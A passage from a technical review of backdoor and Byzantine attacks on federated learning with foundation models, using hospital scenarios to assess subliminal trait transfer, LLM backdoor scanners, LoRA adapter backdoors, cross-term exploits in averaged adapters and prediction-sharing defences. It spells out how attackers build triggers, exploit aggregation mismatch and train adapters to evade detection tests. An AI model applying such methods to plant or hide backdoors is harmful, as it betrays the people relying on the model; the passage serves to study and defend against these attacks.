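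Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, weakened or vanished when the prompt changed between training and testing, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA can't fully explain it.

A hospital with its own model architecture mostly needs to know whether traits can transfer between models that don't share a base. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, which belongs to a different model family. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between two families when they tested letter-counting skill. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. In that test, 14% of students favoured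 the teacher's animal more than any control student did, typically by 2.5 percentage points. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, typically by 35 points.

*Phantom Transfer* reports much stronger transfer between model families, using data with ordinary content. Teacher models with a hidden preference, such as admiration for a politician, wrote short answers to everyday questions. Student models from other families acquired the preference from these answers even after filters had removed every visible reference to it. In one test, the preference appeared in 74% of a Llama model's answers and 96% of a Qwen model's, compared with none after training on clean data. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when given a full description of the attack. A backdoored version, in which the preference appeared only when the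 prompt mentioned a certain person, also survived filtering.

In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, having another model paraphrase every answer more than halved the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini for three of the four preferences, in one case from 78% to 24%, but not for the fourth. They describe the effect of their strongest defences as marginal, which understates this result. Mixing in clean data from another source should also help, because their main datasets were entirely poisoned and the success rate depended on the poisoned share.

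All these students were language models, and the traits were mostly preferences or styles of answering. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier work had studied nothing else. A ResNet-18 that classifies chest X-rays shares no weights with the image generator that made its training data, and it can output only three diagnoses. These studies give little reason to expect subliminal transfer in that case, though none of them tested it. The risk is more direct when a client's language model is derived from the server's, as the emulator in offsite tuning is.

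Screening also requires access to the data. FedMD's clients can easily inspect a sample of the synthetic examples, but GPT-FL's clients never receive the pictures, so they would have to ask for them or trust the company's screening.

### Scanning the foundation model

Scanning a downloaded model's weights before use can find a backdoor that someone planted by poisoning the model during training, which is the older danger. Even a perfect scanner would have missed the attacks that Li, Wu and Wang measured, because those attacks worked through the queries.

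Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three regularities:

- Backdoored models memorise the data that planted the backdoor. If the prompt consists only of the markers that normally open a chat, they often reproduce fragments of it.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
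- Approximate triggers often work, sometimes even a single token of the real one, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects leaked text, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by how strongly they cause these effects. It only runs the model forwards, with no training, which limits the compute it needs. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper that describes the scanner, reports that the leaks can include complete poisoning examples with the trigger, prompt and target output.

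According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed target output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. If false alarms are negligible, passing the scan reduces the odds that a model has such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. But 13 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are negligible. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

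BAIT, another scanner, looks for target outputs that the model links together unusually strongly, rather than for triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives its average ROC-AUC as 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the alternatives, in experiments on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. A randomly chosen backdoored model therefore scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. The error rates in use would depend on where the company sets the threshold. BAIT doesn't need the weights, and the experiments included three closed OpenAI models.

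A third method examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from the weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary by it. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The tests used small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it.

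The scanners do worse when the trigger is a meaning or some other property of the input. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor whose trigger was not a word or phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a model with a backdoor for prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, could work out semantic triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

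Microsoft hasn't tested its scanner on multimodal models, so its results don't cover systems that generate synthetic medical scans. A hospital also can't scan a foundation model it never receives. It has to rely on a report from the company that holds the model, which gives little assurance if that company is the attacker.

### Checks with the client's own data

A client can always examine the model it will use. The table lists what each check requires. Several entries are inferences from how the methods work, since few of these checks have results from a federation with a foundation-model server.

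| Check | Data the client needs | What it must know about the trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing triggered inputs | A few labelled scans | The trigger or something close to it | Very small |
| Searching for a trigger | Clean scans | Its general form, such as a small patch | A separate search for every class |
| Own activation bounds | Clean scans, some labelled | Nothing, if the trigger causes large activations | A short optimisation |
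| Pruning | Clean scans, some labelled | Nothing, if the trigger uses idle neurons | A few passes through the data and some accuracy |
| Fine-tuning | Many labelled scans | Nothing | Training time, repeated after each new model |
| Filtering inputs during use | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | False alarms for as long as the model is in use |

Testing requires few resources but depends on a good guess at the trigger. With language models, an approximate trigger often works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour. Asking a language model about its preferences is less reliable. In Draganov and colleagues' audits, direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the models with an unconditional preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of the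 clean model. They worked much less well on backdoored models.

A client that has no guess about the trigger can search for one. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that, when applied to scans, makes the model assign most of them to that class. If "no tumour" needs only a small patch while every other diagnosis needs large changes, the patch may be a trigger. The search needs no poisoned examples, but it assumes a compact trigger and would probably miss one that consists of the overall look of scans from one make of scanner. Bi and Li rejected this kind of search for the server because repeating it throughout training takes too long. A hospital could search only the final model, which would take three searches if there are three diagnoses.

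A client that knows the trigger can repair its model fairly simply by adding the trigger to its own scans, keeping the correct labels and training on them. In Li, Wu and Wang's 2023 FedMD experiments, reviews that contained the trigger but had correct labels seem to have had this effect by accident, and in one federation the attacker's label almost disappeared from the predictions.

Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning don't require knowledge of the trigger, but they have worked less well than methods that do. As the previous section described, pruning left most of the backdoor in place, while fine-tuning on clean images removed most of it in one experiment and little in another. Backdoors may be even harder to remove from large language models. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports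 that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activations, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

A hospital should repair the last model it receives, and then stop accepting updates or repeat the repair after each one. If it repairs its model in round 20 and accepts a new one in round 21, the server's next distillation on poisoned data can bring the backdoor back. A small hospital may find this hard, since it may have joined the federation partly because it had too few labelled scans to retrain a network thoroughly.

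Filtering leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to block the inputs that set it off. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for language models with a backdoored adapter by looking for spikes in the output of the adapter's matrix $A$. Across five types of attack, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and let through 96.6% of clean ones. Those rates would still create a lot of extra work in a hospital where triggers are rare. If 10 in 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, the filter would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 340 harmless prompts, which somebody would have to check.

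## Malicious clients that send adapters, prompts or classifier heads

A company that wants hospitals to improve its foundation model has to add parameters they trained to it, so a malicious hospital can send a backdoor in those parameters. In offsite tuning, a hospital returns a few trained layers and the company inserts them into the original model. In federated LoRA, each hospital trains the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, the server averages each matrix across hospitals, and the model adds the product of the averages to its frozen weights.

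In most of the experiments, every client has a copy of the language model and the server only aggregates their adapters, which is a simpler arrangement than the company's.

### Why a frozen backbone does not prevent a backdoor

The backbone is the part of the model that stays frozen. With LoRA, a layer with frozen weights $W$ turns its input $h$ into $Wh + BAh$. Suppose the bright square in the corner of a scan adds an amount $c$ to $h$ in some direction $u$, a vector of length 1, and ordinary scans have almost nothing in that direction. The attacker can set $A = u^\top$ and $B = v$, which is the smallest possible LoRA adapter. On a scan with the square, the adapter adds

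$$BA(h + cu) = v\,(u^\top h) + c\,v \approx c\,v$$

It adds almost nothing on an ordinary scan. The attacker chooses $v$ to push the later layers towards "no tumour". The backbone weights $W$ never change, so an integrity check on the backbone would pass.

This works only if the frozen layers respond distinctively to the square, because otherwise the adapter has no direction $u$ to use. An adapter in the early layers can avoid this problem by creating a signal for later layers to detect. The design of offsite tuning suggests that a client could do this, since it trains both the first and the last layers. It could mark triggered scans in the first layers and respond to the mark in the last, provided the mark survives the company's middle layers. The client could test this only on the emulator.

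A client that trains only the classification layers at the end of a network has much less freedom.

### Classifier heads

Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Let's focus*, using a server that held its own model. For images, the model was ResNet-18 trained on half of each dataset, which is far narrower than a foundation model. For text, it was BERT, a pre-trained language model. The server froze the feature-extraction layers, gave every client a copy, and aggregated only the classification layers that the clients trained.

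In the main test, one of ten clients was malicious and about 1% of the training images were poisoned. The server used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a larger set with the same ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
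|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed pattern (DBA) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Trained trigger (A3FL) | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Arazzi and colleagues' attack | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

Ordinary triggers failed almost completely, so freezing the feature extractor did give some protection. The new attack gets past it by building the trigger out of features that the frozen layers already recognise:

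1. The malicious client takes an image $x$ and uses Grad-CAM, a tool that maps which parts of an image influence a network's decision, to find the most important region.
2. It replaces that region with random pixels, which gives a new image $\tilde x$.
3. It adjusts those pixels until $\tilde x$ affects the network in the same way as a real image $x^*$ of the target class. Write $M$ for the network, $W$ for its weights and $L$ for the classification loss. The client minimises

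$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_W L(M(\tilde x), y^*),\ \nabla_W L(M(x^*), y^*)\big)$$

4. It adds the finished images to its training data with the target label $y^*$.

The trigger's position mattered a great deal. When the client optimised a patch in the same way but always put it in the corner, the attack succeeded on only 8% to 32% of images, even with 30% of the data poisoned. The full attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. A version that kept the altered region closer to the original image still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time.

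It is less clear how much of this is a backdoor. The trigger covers the main object in the picture with features of another class, so even a clean classifier might give some of those pictures the target label. Arazzi and colleagues' main results don't include the same triggers' success rate in a federation without an attacker.

Two of their other findings make this gap more important. Reducing the attacker's share from one client in ten to one in 100 changed the success rate by no more than about five points, and it stayed above 60% on every dataset. When the attacker left after ten rounds, ten more rounds of honest training lowered the success rate by only about 5% on average. Arazzi and colleagues attribute both results to the frozen features, which honest clients can't change. But both would also follow if the altered image caused most of the misclassification and the poisoned classifier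 contributed very little. Then the attack would still be dangerous, but removing the malicious client would not stop it.

The same question applies to the text results. The client replaced the most influential words in each text with words associated with the target class. This succeeded on 71% of film reviews, but a positive review may no longer be positive once its most positive words have been replaced.

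Arazzi and colleagues tried six defences. Some worked on particular datasets, but none stopped the attack on all of them. They tested what they describe as a worst case, in which the attacker had the public training data, the feature extractor and its gradients. A malicious hospital that never receives the company's model would have to build its triggers on an emulator or another substitute.

A real foundation model might offer less protection than ResNet-18 did. The smaller network did not respond to the fixed patterns because its training had not required it to detect them. A model trained on broad data can distinguish many objects, words and textures, so more triggers would already have a direction $u$. None of the experiments described here tested this.

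### Why averaging LoRA factors is not linear

Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately does not give the average of the clients' changes, and can even produce a change that no client made. Suppose two clients send the one-number factors $(B, A) = (2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Each client's product is 0, so neither update would change the model on its own. The server averages the factors and gets $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, which changes the model by $1 \times 1 = 1$.

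For $K$ clients of equal size, multiplying out the two averages gives

$$\bar B \bar A = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i} B_i A_i + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i \neq j} B_i A_j$$

The second sum pairs one client's $B$ with another client's $A$. Ten clients produce 90 of these cross terms and only ten terms in which the same client trained both matrices. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) calls the gap between this result and the average of the products "aggregation mismatch". *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) argues that the mismatch is structural and explains why the method is fragile when clients have non-IID data.

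A single attacker can exploit the cross terms. Suppose nine honest clients each send $B = 0.1$ and $A = 1$, so each changes the model by 0.1. The attacker sends $B = 5$ and $A = 0$. Examining each client's product would show no change from the attacker, because its product is 0. But the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, getting 0.59 and 0.9, so the model changes by 0.53, more than five times what any honest client intended.

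A limit on the size of $B$ would catch this attacker, but checking the factors separately can miss others. Suppose the honest clients send $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so that both products are −1, and an attacker sends $(1, 1)$. Its $B$ and $A$ each match a value that an honest client sent, but their product is +1, which moves the model the opposite way. The server therefore has to check each client's product and also the combined product $\bar B \bar A$ before adding it to the model.

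*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on servers that check only the LoRA factors $B$ and $A$. The server aggregates LoRA adapters as FedIT does and has no foundation model of its own. Each malicious client picks a harmful change to the model, then searches for factors that look statistically normal but whose product moves the shared model towards that change. It does this in small steps over many rounds. The attackers don't need access to other clients' data and don't need to coordinate.

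Dong and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 0.83 to 0.71. On ChatGLM-6B, grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3 on their measure, while most long answers kept their length. This damage doesn't depend on a trigger, so it is better evidence for a Byzantine attack than for a backdoor. An attacker could presumably use the same method to aim for a backdoored product, since the search doesn't depend on what the harmful change does.

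They call the vulnerability irreducible, which goes too far. They also acknowledge that a server could reason about the products with low-rank algebra and that existing systems avoid this for simplicity. The algebra is short. The inner product of two clients' changes is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\ B_2A_2 \rangle = \operatorname{tr}\big[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\big]$$

For adapters of rank 8, both brackets are 8 × 8 matrices, however large the layer is. Inner products are enough to calculate lengths, distances and angles, so a server could run Krum or FLAME's filter on the adapter products without computing a full matrix of 16.8 million numbers. It could use the same method to measure the gap between $\bar B \bar A$ and the average product. Rules that treat every weight separately, such as the median, would still need the full matrices.

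Other designs avoid the mismatch. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) summarises three of them:

- FFA-LoRA freezes $A$ at its random starting value and averages only $B$. Since every client has the same $A$, the average of the $B$s gives exactly the average of the products.
- FLoRA stacks the clients' matrices instead of averaging them. Placing $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and $A_1$ above $A_2$ gives the product $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, with no cross terms.
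- FedSA-LoRA trains both matrices but shares only $A$. Each client keeps its own $B$.

Researchers designed FFA-LoRA, FLoRA and FedSA-LoRA for accuracy and low communication, and usually compare them on those measures. The following effects on security are inferences. FFA-LoRA and FLoRA restore the linearity that classical defences need, but a backdoor in the product of one client's adapter matrices still goes into the total. FedSA-LoRA gives an attacker less control, because the attacker can determine which features the adapter picks out but not how an honest client's model responds to them.

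Continuous prompts also avoid the problem with products, because each is a single list of numbers to which a median or a size limit applies directly. However, a prompt's effect on the model's answers is still far from linear, so the average of two harmless prompts may not be harmless. The BadPrompt attack on continuous prompts did not involve a federation.

The harm from a bad prompt also depends on who uses it. In Fed-BBPT, a backdoor would reach the clients who use the shared prompt generator, but it would reach the company's other customers only if the company adopted the prompts for its own service.

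### FedGraph and the search for suspicious agreement

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests of LoRA backdoors. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tuned a shared language model (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B), and the server only aggregated their adapters. Each malicious client poisoned half of its local data from the start and scaled up its update by 20%.

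The triggers were words or phrases such as "BadMagic" or "Current year: 2024". The attackers wanted the model to insult the user, refuse harmless requests, misjudge film reviews, or be jailbroken into complying with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Chen and colleagues compared plain averaging with three defences: FLAME, their own FedGraph, and FreqFed, which converts the updates to the frequency domain and clusters them by their low-frequency components.

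The table gives success rates for LLaMA-2 with and without the trigger, averaged over five ways of building the trigger.

| Attacker's goal | Plain averaging (with / without) | FLAME (with / without) | FreqFed (with / without) | FedGraph (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 68% / 1% | 74% / 2% | 72% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Refusals | 61% / 0% | 59% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Misjudged reviews | 72% / 45% | 76% / 41% | 68% / 41% | 41% / 40% |
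| Jailbreaks | 47% / 44% | 46% / 42% | 46% / 45% | 7% / 0% |

FLAME and FreqFed were often no better than plain averaging. In the tests with insults, FLAME caught 8% to 31% of the malicious updates and rejected 40% to 61% of the honest ones. A filter with those error rates can make a backdoor stronger, because it leaves the attackers with a larger share of the average.

The jailbreak figures are poor evidence about backdoors. With plain averaging, the trigger raised the jailbreak rate by only about three points, so nearly all of the harm occurred without it. The malicious clients had mostly made the model less willing to refuse in general. That attack is serious, and FedGraph largely prevented it, but ordinary safety tests would reveal it without the trigger.

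Chen and colleagues summarise FedGraph as bringing attack success below 10%. The rate on the film reviews was about 41%, but it was 40% without the trigger, so FedGraph seems to have removed the backdoor there as well. Some individual attacks are more important exceptions, with rates such as 21% for jailbreaking and 18% for refusal on LLaMA-2.

FedGraph starts from the idea that malicious clients agree with each other unusually well, because they share a goal, while honest clients with different data pull in different directions. In each round the server does the following:

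1. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers from the resulting network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else.
3. It clusters the clients by these three numbers, with a minimum cluster size of just over half the clients, and gives clients outside the main cluster no weight.

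An example in the paper shows that FedGraph works for a slightly different reason from the one Chen and colleagues emphasise. One round fits their premise: the four malicious clients had three links each, so they were all connected to each other, and the six honest clients had none. In another round, the malicious clients again had three links each, but the honest clients had five each and were closer together than the malicious ones. FedGraph separated the groups in both rounds because the six honest clients had similar numbers of links and formed a majority.

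This also suggests why a lone attacker is hard to find. If the honest clients have no links, a single malicious client has none either and looks the same as they do. With one attacker, FedGraph's detection rate fell to between 30% and 40%. The attack was also weaker, with an average success rate of 10% under plain averaging, though one type of trigger still reached 37%.

A lone attacker could try to compensate by scaling up its update, but Chen and colleagues report that a scaling factor of 2 broke the language model, which began to repeat "2024 2024". This may be partly because a client that doubles both $B$ and $A$ quadruples their product $BA$.

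Their tests of adaptive attackers covered smaller groups and lower poisoning rates, but not attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from each other, which is the obvious response to a defence that detects agreement between updates.

The models' poor performance is another reason for caution. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed evenly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. In the test of ordinary performance, plain averaging scored about 256,000, FLAME 101,000 and FreqFed 459,000. FedGraph scored 353, which is far better but still poor. The comparison is therefore partly between damaged models, and a hospital would probably have noticed the damage before it noticed any backdoor.

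### Poison spread thinly over many clients

Honest clients can also introduce a backdoor, like the hospital that unknowingly trained on tampered public scans. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer questions, and the server again only aggregated them. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf".

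When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread over the clients, the attack succeeded on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered questions. At 2%, it still succeeded on more than 70%. The ordinary word worked about as well as the rare strings.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the backdoor as a signal. They write the update of a client with poisoned data as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k$$

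where $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ is the part that teaches the backdoor, $\lambda$ is its share and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts of different clients point in nearly the same direction, so they survive averaging. Independent noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ as the number of clients $K$ grows. A small $\lambda$ can therefore be hard to see in any one update and still shape the shared model.

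They measured the signal by comparing the average update of clients with poisoned data to that of clients without. It rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then faded. The model had learned the backdoor by then, so the poisoned examples no longer produced large gradients. A server that began to inspect updates late in training could find nothing unusual in a model that already had a backdoor. (The measurement itself is no use as a defence, because it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.)

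Zhao and colleagues found that Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. FoundationFL did not, and the rate rose with the number of affected clients. All three defences failed once more than half were affected. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" in this setting.

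That failure follows from how the rules work. If every client's update contains the same shift, the median and Krum keep it, as they do when the server sends out a backdoored starting model. If six of ten clients have poisoned data, a filter that favors the majority keeps the poisoned updates. FedGraph has this weakness too, since it keeps a cluster of more than half the clients. If all ten clients have a little poisoned data, no separate group stands out as suspicious. Zhao and colleagues didn't test FedGraph, so its failure here is an inference.

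The two studies disagree about FreqFed. It stopped the backdoor in Zhao and colleagues' tests with a minority of affected clients but did almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' tests with a minority of attackers. Zhao and colleagues used IID data and Chen and colleagues used non-IID data, which probably explains part of the difference, because normal updates are easier to identify when honest clients are alike. The poisoned clients in Chen and colleagues' tests also had much more poisoned data and larger adapters. No experiment separates the effects of these differences. Hospitals that specialise in different diseases are closer to the non-IID case.

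### Testing what an adapter does

A server or client that has the base model can load a received adapter and see how the model behaves. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in CHORUS, a system with no server. Sixteen participants each have a copy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B. Each participant exchanges LoRA adapters with three neighbours and averages the ones it receives with its own.

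One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing "BadMagic". Without a defence, its direct neighbours came to refuse an average of 48% to 63% of requests with this trigger, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. They also passed the backdoor on. Their refusal rate stayed near normal for roughly the first ten rounds, so early testing would have been misleading.

This lone attacker did much better than the lone attackers in Chen and colleagues' federation, probably because each neighbour averages only four adapters, which gives the attacker a weight of 25% instead of 10%. It also discarded the adapters it received, so honest training never diluted its backdoor.

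CHORUS runs two tests on each adapter. In the first, the receiver gives the model a few example requests with answers, one of which pairs a made-up trigger word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. The receiver then makes a new request containing the same word. A model with a backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than one with a clean adapter, even though the word is not the real trigger. All receivers vote, and they reject the adapter if most of them see refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

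The second test looks for an answer that the adapter has memorised. The receivers first prompt the adapter and collect phrases that keep recurring in its answers. For each phrase $y$, they measure how much the model's average log-probability per token rises when $y$ appears in an example. Call this rise $\Delta(\theta, y)$ for an adapter $\theta$. A clean model finds the phrase unlikely until it sees the example, so the rise is large. A model that has memorised the phrase already finds it likely, so the rise is close to zero. The receiver compares the neighbour's adapter $\theta_j$ with its own, $\theta_i$:

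$$r = \frac{\Delta(\theta_j, y)}{\Delta(\theta_i, y)}$$

and rejects the neighbour's if $r < 0.1$. In one case the attacker's refusal phrase gave −0.08 for the attacker's adapter and 1.07 for the receiver's, so $r$ was about −0.07. Honest adapters never scored below 0.11 in these runs, and most were near 1.

In the main experiments, CHORUS rejected every backdoored adapter in every round and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%. Biswas and colleagues also tried AlignIns, a defence that compares the signs and directions of updates. They applied it to the products $BA$ rather than to the factors $B$ and $A$, because different factors can give the same product. AlignIns still rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed between 3% and 25% of the backdoored ones.

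Two other methods did badly on these adapters. The approach behind Microsoft's scanner relies on models leaking their triggers, but an adapter with a 100% attack success rate produced more than 586,000 characters of text without the trigger appearing once. The other method, a classifier that judges adapters from their weights, had apparently learned to recognise participants that don't average in their neighbours' adapters. It caught the attacker that skipped this step, but when the attacker averaged as an honest participant would, it caught none of 22 cases, although the backdoor still worked perfectly.

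Behavioural tests are harder, but not impossible, to fool in this way. Biswas and colleagues trained an attacker to pass the first test, and by round 15 it scored below the 25% threshold with all three receivers, but the second test still detected it. They ran this experiment once and did not train an attacker against the second test.

The tests also slow training, which took three to four times as long with CHORUS as without it. Both tests look for refusals that use a fixed phrase the adapter has memorised. An adapter that makes a model miss tumours produces no such telltale phrase, since "no tumour" is also the correct answer for most healthy scans. A company would have to design a different test for it.

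A company with its own foundation model can at least test the adapters that hospitals send. It can load each one into the real model, which the hospitals can't do in offsite tuning, and compare the results with those of an adapter it trained on data it trusts. If it uses secure aggregation, it can test only the combined adapter, so it could detect a problem but not identify which hospital to exclude.

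## Byzantine clients that send predictions or representations

A hospital that sends predictions adds no parameters to the company's model. It can only influence the labels on which the company trains that model. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, analysed how much this restricts a Byzantine client. They used a simple algorithm called FedDistill:

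1. The server sends its current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its private data.
3. Each client sends class probabilities for every example in an unlabelled public dataset.
4. The server averages the probabilities for each example and trains its own model to match them.

Because of step 1, the server and all clients have the same architecture, so this setup is not yet a foundation-model server with domain-model clients. The analysis mostly concerns steps 3 and 4, which would be the same if the architectures differed.

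### What a Byzantine client can change

Under weight averaging, a single client can set the new model to anything it likes, as the smallest of the three hospitals did. In FedDistill, a client has to send numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for each example. Write $\alpha$ for the share of Byzantine clients, $\bar Y_B$ for their average prediction and $\bar Y_H$ for the honest average. The server trains on

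$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H + \alpha\,\bar Y_B$$

For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is $J^\top(p - Y)$. Here $p$ is the model's own prediction, $Y$ is the label and $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's logits with respect to its weights. The label enters linearly, so the attackers change the gradient by

$$\lVert J^\top(\bar Y - \bar Y_H) \rVert = \alpha\,\lVert J^\top(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_H) \rVert \le C\alpha\,\lVert \bar Y_B - \bar Y_H \rVert \le \sqrt2\,C\alpha$$

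$C$ is the largest factor by which $J^\top$ can stretch a vector. The $\sqrt2$ is the largest possible distance between two probability vectors, reached when they put all their probability on different classes, as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do.

Roux and colleagues also prove that training on the altered labels comes close to solving the honest problem. If training runs long enough, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most about $2\alpha^2C^2$ at some step.

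The bound can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, since $C$ depends on the weights and the examples and may be large for a big network. It also treats the honest predictions as fixed, but from the second round on, honest clients start from a model that the attackers have influenced, so their predictions may get worse too.

### When the label flips

Suppose the honest hospitals' average prediction for a scan is 0.6 for tumour, 0.3 for swelling and 0.1 for healthy, and every Byzantine hospital predicts swelling with probability 1.

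| Byzantine share | Tumour | Swelling | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.080 |
| 25% | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

At 20% the right answer is still on top, but at 25% it has lost its place. The two are equal when $0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.3(1-\alpha) + \alpha$, which gives $\alpha = 0.3/1.3$, or about 23%. In general, if the right answer leads by $m$ in the honest average, attackers need a share of

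$$\alpha^* = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

When the honest clients' lead is 0.9, attackers need 47% of the clients to flip a label. Attackers with 10% of the clients can flip only labels where the honest lead is below 0.11. They can still make other labels less certain, and the server's model learns that uncertainty.

### Random labels and stronger attacks

Roux and colleagues tested FedDistill with 20 clients, 10 rounds and several image classifiers. They compared it with weight averaging by training ResNet-18 on CINIC-10. Weight averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients were Byzantine, while FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% were Byzantine.

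But the two systems faced different attacks. In FedDistill, the attackers agreed on a random label for each image. In weight averaging, they sent Gaussian noise instead of weights, which is far more drastic. Attackers who trained on random labels and sent the resulting weights would be a closer match, and would probably do less damage. The test also used plain averaging, without Krum or the median. The theoretical difference doesn't depend on this experiment, but the estimated size of the gap does.

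Random labels are also a weak attack because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. Roux and colleagues designed two stronger ones:

- The loss maximisation attack (LMA) puts everything on the class that the honest clients consider least likely for that image.
- The class prior attack (CPA) puts everything on the class least similar to the one the honest clients predict. If they predict "ship", the attackers might answer "dog". The similarities come from a pre-trained model, by measuring which classes' probabilities tend to rise and fall together.

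The table shows final accuracy when nine of the 20 clients are Byzantine. The last three columns are defences. Clothing1M is a large set of clothing photographs.

| Data and attack | All honest | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random labels | 80.2% | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10, LMA | 80.2% | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
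| CINIC-10, CPA | 80.2% | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 87.7% | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CPA | 87.7% | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LMA | 66.8% | 41.8% | 51.3% | 44.6% | 57.2% |
| Clothing1M, LMA | 69.0% | 40.3% | 58.3% | 61.4% | 68.3% |

Prediction sharing is therefore much less robust than the random-label test suggests. But the attackers had unusual advantages. They made up almost half of the federation and saw every honest client's predictions before sending their own. CPA also had access to its pre-trained model, an assumption that Roux and colleagues call unrealistic and use to estimate the worst case.

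These results are weak evidence of what smaller groups of attackers can do, because LMA maximises the server's loss rather than the number of flipped labels. In the example above, attackers using LMA would choose "healthy" and would need a 33% share to make it the top answer, compared with 23% for "swelling".

### How ExpGuard works

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the predictions. Cronus, a defence from 2019, discards the half of the predictions that look most like outliers. Both treat each image separately, so a client that attacked every previous image starts the next one with a clean record. ExpGuard, Roux and colleagues' own defence, keeps a record for each client:

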